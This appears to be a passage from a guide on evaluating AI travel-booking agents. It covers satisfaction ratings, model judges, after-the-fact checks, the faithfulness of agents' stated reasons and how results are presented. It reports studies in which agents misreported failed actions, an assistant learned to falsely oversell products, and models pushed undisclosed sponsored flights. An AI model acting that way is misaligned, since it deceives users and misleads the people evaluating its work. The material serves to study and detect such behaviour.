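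This judge ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates did, with a correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates were at least 10 points apart, it ranked the worse one higher less than 1 percent of the time. When they were closer, it ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31 percent (95 percent range 11.6 to 50.0), compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Some of the 27 may not be the judge's mistakes, because the stronger agents' success rates each have a standard error of 3 or 4 points. A developer choosing between two versions of a good agent is usually comparing a close pair. Leaving pairs unranked when their scores were too close cut the error to 14.8 percent, but it left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

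Judges may also favour their own company's models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the others. Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference, although the calculation cannot show which judge is biased. Opus 4.8 still ranked three OpenAI models highest, even though a Claude agent completed the most tasks.

### How well the finding holds up

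The written instructions told the human raters to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. Ratings given under such instructions will probably be only loosely related to success. The raters also read only the visible conversation, so they could not discover that the T-shirt order was unchanged, and they had no order of their own at stake.

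Zhou and colleagues remove one of these objections. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 similar tasks, talk to the agent themselves and then judge whether it had succeeded. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the checking program marked as failures and in about 67 percent of those it marked as successes, so being the customer evidently did not help them tell the two apart. But they could not see the database, and because their requests were invented, they had much less reason to read the ticket than a real traveller would.

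The program may also be wrong about which tasks succeeded, because it required the final database to match an expected one. Zhou and colleagues cite audits that found faulty tasks in the benchmark they used, and *ReIn* (2026) removed noisy annotations from the same benchmark before using it. Bodhwani and colleagues used that benchmark's successor and do not claim that people would agree with the program about which tasks succeeded.

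Random mistakes in the program's verdicts would weaken the measured link between satisfaction and success, but a strong link would still be visible. If 10 percent of the verdicts were wrong at random, a true gap of 30 points in failure rates would still show up as 24. Systematic mistakes are more worrying because they could hide a real link completely. This could happen if the program tends to fail agents that found an unexpected solution the customer liked, since it would then record failures for satisfied customers.

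A separate experiment largely avoids this problem because some of its agents were deliberately impaired. It tested 12 versions of one model, four with limits so tight that they almost never finished a task. Human raters gave the eight working versions an average of about 4.2 and three of the impaired ones between 2.7 and 3.1, so people did notice failures that disrupted the conversation. The fourth impaired version was pleasant until it had to stop after six steps. It completed no tasks, yet it was rated 4.6, higher than seven of the eight working versions.

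A booking agent's worst mistakes are often ones the traveller doesn't notice, such as buying a second ticket without mentioning it. Travellers do notice smaller problems, such as being asked for the date three times.

### Before and after the user checks

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected satisfaction ratings on 74 tasks from existing benchmarks, 38 for finding information and 36 for taking actions on replica websites. A language model played 44 personas in four groups: experts, older adults, young adults, and practical users with a deadline. It rewrote each task as that person might ask for it, answered the agent's questions, and rated the result from 1 to 5. For action tasks, it gave a second rating after seeing what had changed on the site. Because all the users were simulated, their ratings are evidence about the method rather than about real customers.

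Across nine agents, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the personas' requests. In the 12 travel tasks, completion also fell, from 0.73 to between 0.45 and 0.57, depending on the group, and satisfaction at delivery fell from 3.65 to between 2.74 and 3.03.

Part of this drop comes from the checks, which still tested the original instructions even when a persona had asked for something else. In 11.2 percent of the 1,230 cases that scored lower than the original request, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to. In 17.1 percent, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. But in 59.9 percent, the agent acted on something the user had said and got it wrong.

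Completing the task did not guarantee satisfaction either. The simulated users gave the top rating to 62.7 percent of fully completed persona requests, compared with 84.1 percent of fully completed original requests. A persona may have wanted something that the check didn't cover, such as a shorter answer. But the original requests came from a simulated user with no profile, who may also have been easier to please.

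When an action failed, users' average satisfaction fell from 3.55 at delivery to 2.39 after verification, and the share who believed the task was done fell from 56 to 27 percent. The table breaks down the 343 actions that failed for a persona but had succeeded with the original instruction.

| What happened | Cases | Rating at delivery | Rating after verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped where the user had asked it to | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 |
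| Agent failed and described the outcome accurately | 130 | 3.13 | 2.31 |
| Agent failed and misreported the outcome | 75 | 3.47 | 2.63 |

Agents that misreported a failure got higher ratings at delivery than agents that admitted one, and they kept most of that advantage after the user had seen the site. The failures may have differed in other ways, but an evaluator who rewards satisfaction at delivery could easily reward false reports.

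The first row shows a flaw in the second rating. These users had asked for a draft, or to review or finish the task themselves, and the agent did as they asked. But the model playing the user still had the original instruction, which called for the final step, so it marked the agent down when it saw that nothing had changed. A real traveller who said "show me before you pay" would not expect to have a ticket yet. An evaluator should check whether the agent stopped in the right place, instead of assuming that an unchanged booking system means failure.

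Given one successful action and one failed one, the rating at delivery would rank the successful one higher about 62 percent of the time, and the rating after verification would do so about 76 percent of the time. Some of this improvement is circular, because the user giving the second rating has just seen much of the information the checking program uses.

Two human annotators also rated a sample of the results. Each annotator's rating matched the simulated user's rating at delivery about 37 percent of the time and was within one point of it just under 80 percent of the time. The annotators agreed more closely with a model that judged from outside the conversation, perhaps because they were outsiders too. None of these raters was the person who needed the task done, so their disagreement doesn't show whose ratings were right.

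### Ratings with hindsight

A rating at delivery is partly a forecast of how things will turn out, and the agent supplies much of the information behind it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training a model on such ratings. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after each conversation. They trained another on ratings given after the rater had seen a language model's simulation of what would happen after the purchase. The raters in training were also language models, but the researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people.

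Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to rely on the assistant to learn what each product offered. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
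|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from choices to return the item | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who used only the first rating would have judged the two assistants equally good, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. Asking twice did not by itself lower ratings, since the hindsight-trained assistant's rating barely changed. The other assistant had learned to make products sound better than they were. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Formulas such as PARADISE, which take their weights from user satisfaction, would have the same weakness if users gave their ratings before checking.

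Liang and colleagues also scored each purchase without asking anyone. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If landing by 09:00 were the only requirement for the Chicago trip, A would score 1, B would score 180/320 = 0.56, and C would score −1. This method is good at detecting unsuitable choices like C, but it scores B below A even for the consultant who was glad to pay for the sleep. The researchers set the participants' requirements, so the experiment did not have to account for such preferences.

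The participants also learned only what they had bought, not what it was like to own. For a flight, that is like reading the confirmation. A rating after the trip also reflects waking up for the flight and the journey itself, but it is affected by luck. If fog delays A by three hours, the traveller may rate the agent badly for a choice that was sensible on Sunday. Luck averages out when many travellers use each agent, but it makes a single rating hard to interpret.

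People's regrets also change. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which is about social media use, cites evidence that people regret their actions more in the short term, while regrets about things they didn't do build up over time. A traveller might complain soon after a trip about getting up at 3 a.m. for the flight, and months later regret not flying in the night before.

The evaluator also has to separate regret about the agent's choice from other regret. In its instructions for labelling AI conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts regret only if the user connects it to having acted on the AI's guidance, and not if they blame their own decision or their circumstances. The evaluator can use a questionnaire to ask users directly what they blame for their regret.

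### Edits, cancellations, refunds and repeat use

Many users never answer questionnaires, but their behaviour can still be recorded. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), one person said they sometimes give an AI no feedback, and another said they stop once it "gets basic things wrong more than twice". *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) predicts satisfaction with AI summaries in a search engine from how long people look at the summary and the other results, what they click, and how they reword the query. For coding assistants, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) uses a language model to propose predictors of satisfaction, based on signals such as visible errors and what the user does with the code.

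A booking agent leaves similar traces, but each has other possible causes.

| Signal | What it may show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller changes the flight before paying | The agent misjudged their preferences | They formed the preference on seeing the options, or the fare changed |
| The traveller cancels | The booking was wrong | The meeting moved, or the ticket happened to be refundable |
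| The traveller asks for a refund | The agent bought something they didn't want | The airline cancelled, or the price fell |
| The traveller uses the agent again | They were satisfied | They travel often, or their employer requires it |
| The traveller never complains | Nothing went wrong | They haven't noticed, or they have given up |

Edits are probably the most informative, because they happen soon after the agent's choice and show what the traveller preferred instead. If the traveller changes A to B with both prices on the screen, that is evidence that an hour is worth at least $93 to them. But an agent that buys without asking gives the traveller nothing to edit, so counting edits would make it look better than an agent that checks first.

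Cancellations are a noisy measure of how well an agent chooses. Suppose an agent books 1,000 trips and picks a poor flight for 100 of them. Forty travellers cancel because their plans changed, and another 30 cancel because their flight was poor, so the cancellation rate is 7 percent. An agent that made half as many poor choices would have a rate of 5.5 percent, and the evaluator would need about 4,000 bookings per agent to detect that difference reliably. Assigning travellers to agents at random makes changes of plan about equally common for each agent, but an agent that buys refundable tickets may still look worse because its customers are freer to cancel.

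Refund rates have a similar problem, since a traveller stuck with a non-refundable ticket may not bother to ask. An agent that claims refunds when prices fall would also raise the rate by doing its job well. Repeat use is easier to interpret if the evaluator counts only travellers who took another trip and could have booked it some other way. Even then, satisfaction ratings from returning customers will be too high, because unhappy customers have left.

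The absence of complaints is weak evidence of success. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some failure in 63 percent of them. The user gave no open sign of a problem in 79 percent of those failures, and the failure was clearly visible in only 12 percent. The 79 percent figure is high partly because most of the conversations contained a single user message, so the user never replied to the response. In longer conversations it dropped to 50 percent, which is still high enough that an evaluator should not count silent travellers as satisfied.

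### A questionnaire for the Chicago trip

Here the traveller made the request, and the agent booked A on Sunday evening. Ratings run from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), and "can't tell" is also an option for every question.

| When | What the traveller has seen | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, at delivery | The agent's message | 1. Has the agent done what you asked? | Yes; partly; no, it failed; no, it stopped where I wanted; no, it explained why it couldn't |
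| | | 2. How good is this flight for you? | 1–5 |
| | | 3. How well do the agent's reasons support its choice? | 1–5; it gave none |
| | | 4. How easy was the message to use? | 1–5 |
| Sunday, after verification | The airline's confirmation, the card charge and the flights that were on sale | 5. Please answer questions 1 and 2 again. | As before |
| | | 6. Which flight would you take at these prices? | A; B; C; none |
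| | | 7. Would you take B instead of A if B cost $250? | Yes; no |
| Tuesday evening | The trip | 8. Did you reach the meeting on time? | Yes; no |
| | | 9. What was the main thing that went wrong, if anything? | The choice of flight; the airline or the weather; a change of plans; something else; nothing |
| | | 10. Knowing only what you knew on Sunday, would you choose this flight again? | Yes; no |
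| Four weeks later | Any later trips | 11. How did you book your next trip? | With the agent; another way; I haven't taken one |

Travellers may answer separate questions about the flight, the reasons and the message from one general impression. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, raters' scores for satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were so closely related that the researchers treat them as roughly one measure. Asking about the flight again after verification helps, because the traveller can then judge it on more than the agent's message.

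The fall in the flight rating between questions 2 and 5 measures how much better the message made the booking look than it was. If the agent had booked C and presented it well, the rating might fall from 5 to 2. The evaluator should report each agent's average fall next to its final rating. A random third of travellers should skip the Sunday delivery questions, in case people stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

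The evaluator can use the answers to questions 6 and 7 to put a dollar value on a traveller's time when calculating regret. Someone who keeps A when B costs $320 but would switch at $250 values the extra 90 minutes at between $70 and $140, or about $47 to $93 an hour. The evaluator should promise to carry out the answer to question 6 for a few randomly chosen travellers, so that money is at stake. The list of flights should be the saved record of fares that the evaluator uses to calculate regret. It has to be equally complete for every agent, because seeing a cheaper flight can lower a traveller's opinion of a good booking.

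The spread of the second ratings in Liang and colleagues' experiment implies that an evaluator would need completed questionnaires from about 110 travellers per agent to reliably detect a half-point difference on the five-point scale. The result also depends on which travellers reply. Suppose 80 of 100 travellers are satisfied. If 10 percent of the satisfied travellers and 30 percent of the others reply, the evaluator gets eight satisfied answers and six dissatisfied ones, and satisfaction appears to be 57 percent instead of 80. If the travellers who had the most trouble stop answering, satisfaction appears too high instead. The evaluator should publish the response rate for each agent and telephone a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

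The last step is to compare the answers with the state check results in a table like the one for the 150 conversations. Suppose 6 percent of all bookings fail the check. If 6 percent of the bookings that travellers rated 4 or 5 at delivery also fail, those ratings don't help find failed bookings. If only 1 percent of the bookings rated 4 or 5 after verification fail, travellers are catching most of the mistakes by reading the confirmation page, and the agent should probably show it before they close the conversation.

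## Judging the reasons the agent gives

On the questionnaire for the Chicago trip, travellers rate how well the agent's reasons support its choice, but they can mostly judge only how convincing the reasons sound. They haven't seen every flight the agent found, and they can't tell whether it would have booked the same one for some other reason, but an evaluator can check both.

Suppose the agent books flight A and sends this full message: "A is the cheapest nonstop that arrives in time. It leaves at 05:30. B leaves at 07:00 and costs $140 more." A short message contains only the first sentence. Both give the same reason, but the short one omits the 05:30 departure, the detail that would make many people turn A down.

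| Question about the message | Test |
|---|---|
| Are its claims true? | Match each claim to the search record, and look for better options it left out |
| Did its reasons produce the choice? | Change a stated reason and see whether the choice changes |
| Does it help the traveller decide well? | Compare decisions made with and without it to what the traveller wants once fully informed |
| Does it persuade? | Compare how often travellers accept the flight with and without it |

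The answers can differ for the same message. The short message is true and probably persuasive, but it is little help to someone who hates early starts.

### Checking the facts and finding what is missing

The evaluator splits the message into separate claims and looks each one up. The short message makes three:

- A is nonstop.
- A lands early enough for the meeting.
- No other nonstop that lands in time costs less.

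Flight A's entry in the search record shows whether it is nonstop and when it lands. The claim that it is the cheapest nonstop depends on the other flights too, so the evaluator needs both the list of flights the agent saw and the list of flights on sale. If another airline had a $160 nonstop that the agent never looked at, the claim is false, although "the cheapest nonstop I found" would have been true.

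Both messages pass these checks. To catch the omission, the evaluator picks out the flights the agent saw that some travellers would prefer to A. The evaluator excludes C because it lands too late, but keeps B because it suits the consultant. The short message fails because it doesn't mention B.

A message doesn't have to list every alternative. If the agent had also seen flight D, the $230 nonstop that leaves at 06:45, it could have mentioned D and left out B. D is better than A for anyone who values an hour at more than $40, but B is better than D only for someone who values an hour at more than $360.

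Omissions are more worrying when somebody pays the agent's operator to promote a flight. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, found that most of the 23 models they tested would recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative if their instructions mentioned the sponsorship. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten open models and two older ones from OpenAI. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

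The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials. When the user had already asked for the cheaper airline, the models still brought up the sponsored one 42 percent of the time, and in 72 percent of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. When they were first asked for a neutral comparison table, they recommended the sponsored flight only 1.0 percent of the time, so they were evidently able to compare the two flights. An evaluator should save the agent's instructions along with the fares, and check whether the agent's message disclosed any sponsorship mentioned in the instructions.

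### Changing a reason to see whether the choice changes

The reason an agent gives may be true but have had nothing to do with its choice. The agent may have booked an option because it was at the top of the page, then written a reason that happened to fit. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what drove the model's choice. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises some of the earlier evidence. Turpin and colleagues found that models whose answers were driven by a stereotype often didn't mention it in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their written reasoning varied by task and often declined in larger models.

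To test the reason for booking A, the evaluator repeats the request with one fact changed at a time.

| Change to the search results | Flight that the stated reason predicts |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| B's fare falls to $170 | B |
| A gains a stop | B |
| A lands at 10:15 | B |
| B moves to the top of the list | A |
| The site labels B a "best seller" | A |

Each version needs perhaps 20 runs, because an agent may book different flights on identical inputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about faithfulness tests in general, and argues that existing tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves. If the agent books A in 19 of 20 unchanged runs but only 8 of 20 when B is at the top, the order of the list had a large effect that the message didn't mention.

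A reason can also be true but incomplete. If the agent says it chose A for its price but switches to B when A's departure moves to 04:00, the departure time mattered too. Leaving that out is a smaller fault than claiming to care about price and ignoring it.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran this kind of experiment on shopping agents, with 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. Each agent chose between two products while the researchers varied the prices, ratings, order and short sentences such as "This product is a best seller!" When both products had the same price and rating, such a sentence shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 percentage points. With ordinary differences in price and rating, the shift was 13 points, compared with 10 for people. The method still works, although the models tested are now old.

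Cherep and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' reasoning and note which factors it mentioned. The factors mentioned most often were broadly the ones with the largest measured effects, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers trust the experiments more, because the reasoning may not reflect how the agents actually chose and the model reading it may have misunderstood it.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), the agents had to give a brief reason for each purchase. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.1 percent of the time when the product was eighth on the list, and about seven times as often when it was first. No reason that describes the product can explain the difference, because the product was the same in both positions.

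Asking an agent for a reason may change its choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky decisions, found that most models chose more rationally when asked for a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a full mathematical explanation often made their choices less rational than asking for a short one did. The evaluator should therefore ask for reasons in every run, using the same wording as the real product.

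### Predicting what the agent will do next

The evaluator has to guess which facts to change, and may guess wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the first model's answer to the new one.
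3. It predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For flights, an evaluator might show the second model that the agent booked flight A, then have it predict which flight the agent would book from a list with different fares. If its predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the agent's reason and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent of the errors it made without the reason.

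Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so models seem to have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. None of the questions involved choosing from a list of products, so the figures may not apply to booking.

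Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The same test would catch an agent that claimed to book the cheapest nonstop but paid more for a particular airline.

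An agent can also reason well and then book something other than what it decided on. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used simulated poker to examine separately whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that decision. When the models put their decisions in an explicit tag, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its stated decision 0.7 percent of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4 percent. When Wang extracted the decisions from ordinary text, the apparent rate was 22 to 26 percent, mostly because of extraction errors. A booking agent should therefore state its chosen flight number in a fixed field, so the evaluator can compare it with the ticket.

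The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. When an agent misapplied its own stated rule, it almost always erred on the side of caution, and telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. A travel-booking agent that made the same error might promise the cheapest flight landing by 09:00, then book an earlier, more expensive one to be safe. The reason it gave would not match the booking, even if some travellers were grateful for the earlier flight.

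### Helping a traveller decide, or persuading them

Even a true and faithful reason may not be useful. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), list seven aims that an explanation can serve:

- **Effectiveness:** helping people make good decisions.
- **Efficiency:** helping them decide faster.
- **Transparency:** showing why the system recommended the item.
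- **Scrutability:** letting users correct what the system believes about them.
- **Trust:** increasing their confidence in the system.
- **Persuasiveness:** getting them to accept the item.
- **Satisfaction:** making the system pleasant to use.

These aims can conflict, so Tintarev and Masthoff want evaluators to state which one they are measuring. In the message about flight A, "it leaves at 05:30" helps the traveller decide well but makes A harder to sell. A full account of the search would be more transparent but take longer to read. Telling the traveller that B may suit them better could lose the sale of A but lead them to trust the agent more next time.

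Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney separated persuasion from effectiveness in a 2005 experiment on book recommendations. Readers saw an explanation with the title and author hidden, and rated how much they expected to like the book. They then looked at the book's details and rated it again. If the first rating was higher than the second, the explanation had oversold the book. A chart of similar readers' ratings, which earlier research had found persuasive, led people to overrate books. Readers predicted their later opinion better when the explanation was based on the book's keywords or their own past ratings.

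The average gap between the two ratings can hide mistakes. If the short message makes A look too good to consultants and not good enough to students, the errors may cancel out. A safer measure is the number of travellers who make the decision they would have made with full information.

For the Chicago trip, the evaluator could randomly divide 300 travellers into three groups. Everyone sees A's price and arrival time. The first group sees nothing else, the second also gets the short message, and the third gets the full one. Each traveller accepts A or asks for something else, then sees the complete list of flights and chooses again. The invented results below assume that half of each group prefers A after seeing the list and half prefers B.

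| Message | Accept A at first | Of the 50 who prefer A | Of the 50 who prefer B | Right first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 25 | 60% |
| Short | 80 | 45 | 35 | 60% |
| Full | 55 | 45 | 10 | 85% |

The short message raises acceptance by 20 points but doesn't improve decisions, because it persuades as many people who should refuse A as people who should take it. The full message lowers acceptance by five points, but 25 more travellers make the right decision. An evaluator who counted only acceptances would prefer the short message.

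In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Participants also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that an agent should link the reason for its choice to the list of fares.

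In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a random fifth of the e-books in a catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one. When a chatbot only showed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of participants chose one. When the chatbot was told to promote those books, 61.2 percent did, and only 22.3 percent noticed any bias. The chatbot rarely made outright false claims. The best predictors of choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. Checking each claim would not catch a flat description, just as it doesn't catch the short message's omission of B.

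It is less clear whether the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) therefore cautions against reading the experiment as proof that people valued their choices less. But the chatbot's sponsored books were picked at random from the closest matches to each request, so readers probably lost little by switching to one. By contrast, persuading a consultant to choose A over B costs $160 by the earlier estimate.

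People who used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than people who used ordinary search, but they were no more confident that the book was right for them. Satisfaction is therefore no better than acceptance as a measure of whether an explanation helped.

### Plans that people trusted too much

Some agents explain themselves by showing a plan before they act. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. The table shows how many of those 63 trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and how often it did.

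| Task | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied between tasks, even though success ranged from almost never to almost always. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one. He and colleagues think that people trusted such plans because they looked clear and logical. The plan for Japan was correct, but the agent tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have foreseen from the plan.

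Letting people intervene had mixed results. Editing the plans raised the success rate for currency exchange from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, but made plans that were already correct worse, including the one for the flight. Correcting actions during the run was more useful for the trip to Japan, where success rose from 6 to 23 percent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and its plans listed actions rather than reasons. But better models also write more plausible plans, so their remaining errors may be even harder to spot.

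### Whether reasons should count in the score

The best argument for crediting an agent's reasons is that they let users correct its mistakes. Someone who reads "it leaves at 05:30" can ask for B instead, but only if the message arrives before the agent pays. In a conversation from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, GPT-5.5 recorded a $280 flight in its first reply, before the traveller had stated any preference. The traveller objected that it was on the wrong airline and lacked lounge access, and identified the best flight on offer, but by then the test did not allow the agent to change its choice. Credit for a reason should depend on whether the user could still act on it.

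An evaluator can test this argument by planting errors in a random selection of proposed bookings, such as a booking for the wrong Tuesday or a 05:30 departure for someone who had ruled out early starts. Half the travellers see the agent's reasons before approving payment, and the other half see only the booking. The evaluator counts the errors each group catches and the good bookings it spoils, since participants in the study by He and colleagues did both. If the reasons help, travellers who see them should catch more errors, and any increase in spoiled bookings should be smaller than the increase in errors caught.

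The argument against giving agents credit for their reasons is that they will learn to write whatever earns it, as Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant did when it learned to oversell televisions. Model judges can also be misled. Maier and colleagues found that a judge that read the models' hidden reasoning along with their answers put the rate of concealed sponsorship at 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original study. The rate was lower because the word "sponsor" appeared in the reasoning. Showing a judge the agent's tool calls is safer than showing it the agent's account of them.

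An evaluator can test this objection without training a new agent. The agent writes ten messages about flight A, which is right for the students in the test and wrong for the consultants, and the evaluator uses the proposed scoring method to pick the best one. Some students and consultants see that message, and others see one of the ten at random. The score is rewarding persuasion if the chosen message raises acceptance equally in both groups, and useful information if it raises acceptance among students and lowers it among consultants.

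Until a scoring method passes that test, an evaluator should score the booking without considering the agent's reasons. The evaluator can calculate regret without reading the agent's message. A false claim that could have changed the traveller's decision should count as a separate failure, and the evaluator can report omissions, faithfulness and the effect on decisions in separate columns.

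## Judging how results are presented

Two agents can book the same flight for the same reasons but present it differently. The presentations can differ in the facts shown, their order, the length, and the form, such as a sentence, a table or a spoken reply.

Presentation is part of the service, because a traveller who misreads 05:30 as 06:30 will miss their flight, however well it suited them. It can also bias evaluation, because a tidy layout can make people think better of the flight itself. Evaluators should therefore test presentation separately and keep it out of the outcome score.

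### Experiments with spoken flight options

Presentation matters most when the agent speaks, because a listener can't glance back at the first flight while hearing about the third. *A Strategy for Information Presentation in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Demberg, Winterboer and Moore, 2011) reports that nine travel systems from the Communicator programme spent 54 percent of their speaking time presenting information. A typical system read out one flight in full, then waited for the caller to say "next option".

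*Generating Tailored, Comparative Descriptions in Spoken Dialogue* (Moore, Foster and colleagues, 2004) proposed describing only the flights that mattered to a particular user. For a trip from Edinburgh to Brussels, the program told a student who cared most about price about a direct flight for £112, then about a £50 flight with a connection in Dublin. It told a traveller who insisted on business class about a business-class seat on a flight with a connection, then about a direct flight without a business-class seat.

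The program ranked flights by a weighted sum of their features. It took the weights from the user's own ranking of the *N* features:

weight of the feature ranked *n* = [1/*n* + 1/(*n* + 1) + … + 1/*N*] / *N*

With seven features, the user's top feature always gets 37 percent of the weight, whether the user cares about it slightly more or much more than the rest. The student heard about the more expensive flight first because it was direct and landed closer to the requested time, but a student with very little money might disagree with that order. The paper describes the system but does not test it on users.

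Later experiments compared two ways of presenting a long list of flights. Stepwise narrowing groups the flights by shared features and repeatedly asks the user to choose a group, such as business class, until few flights remain. A preference-based summary uses a stored ranking of what the user cares about. It rejects any flight that another flight matches or beats in every respect, states the trade-offs between the rest, and mentions the rejected flights in a phrase.

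In *Information Presentation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Demberg and Moore (2006) asked people to read transcripts of both methods and say which system they would recommend to a friend. Demberg and colleagues repeated this with recordings. In *Evaluating Information Presentation Strategies for Spoken Recommendations*, Winterboer and Moore (2007) had people book flights by voice. In *The Influence of User Tailoring and Cognitive Load on User Performance*, Winterboer, Hu and colleagues (2007) had people do this while steering a driving simulator.

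| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Preference-based summary | Stepwise narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demberg and Moore | 38 readers | Would recommend it | 120 of 190 | 70 of 190 |
| Demberg and colleagues | 40 listeners | Would recommend it | 109 of 200 | 91 of 200 |
| Winterboer and Moore | 34 users | Booked the best flight | 62 of 68 | 50 of 68 |
| Winterboer and colleagues | 16 drivers | Booked the best flight | 26 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

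The readers' preference was clear, but the listeners' preference could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, a hidden researcher interpreted what the users said, and a program wrote the replies. Users of the preference-based summaries needed 10.5 turns per booking, compared with 14.5, and 253 seconds for two bookings, compared with 392. On a seven-point scale, they also rated the summaries easier to understand (5.79 against 5.27) and quicker for finding the best flight (5.63 against 4.86).

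The drivers also finished sooner with the summaries, but their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods, possibly because the questions about the system came at the end of a list of 85. An evaluator who relied on ratings would have missed the shorter conversations.

In an earlier version of the summaries, some replies were so long that drivers made more minor errors. The difference disappeared once the researchers shortened the replies.

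These results probably overstate how much the summaries help. Users played a business traveller whose preferences the researchers had given to the summary program, while the stepwise system had no information about the traveller. The 62 correct bookings therefore reflect better information as well as better presentation. A real agent's record of a traveller's preferences may be wrong, and a summary tailored to it could leave out the flight the traveller wants.

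Winterboer et al. (2011) later tested the effect of wording alone. They compared summaries of three options, such as restaurants or flights, that gave the same facts with and without words that signal a contrast, such as "but" and "only". Among 216 listeners, the added words slightly raised the share of correct answers to comparison questions, such as which restaurant was cheapest, from 46.1 to 50.3 percent. They did not affect recall of single facts, such as which restaurant cost $34.

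### How style changes ratings

Length strongly affects how people rate long documents. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare pieces of legal work that a model had written at different levels of quality. The better piece was nearly always longer, so the researchers had the model write a new version of the weaker piece that exceeded the better one's length by about as much as the original had fallen short of it. In 300 repeated judgments, the lawyers' preference for the better piece fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

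If length helps equally in both directions, its effect was (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points, or about 66 percent of the better piece's original 20.3-point lead over chance. Some of this effect may be legitimate, since a longer version can also contain more useful detail.

Model judges also tend to favor longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after controlling for which model wrote them. In six-turn conversations, the difference was 3 places.

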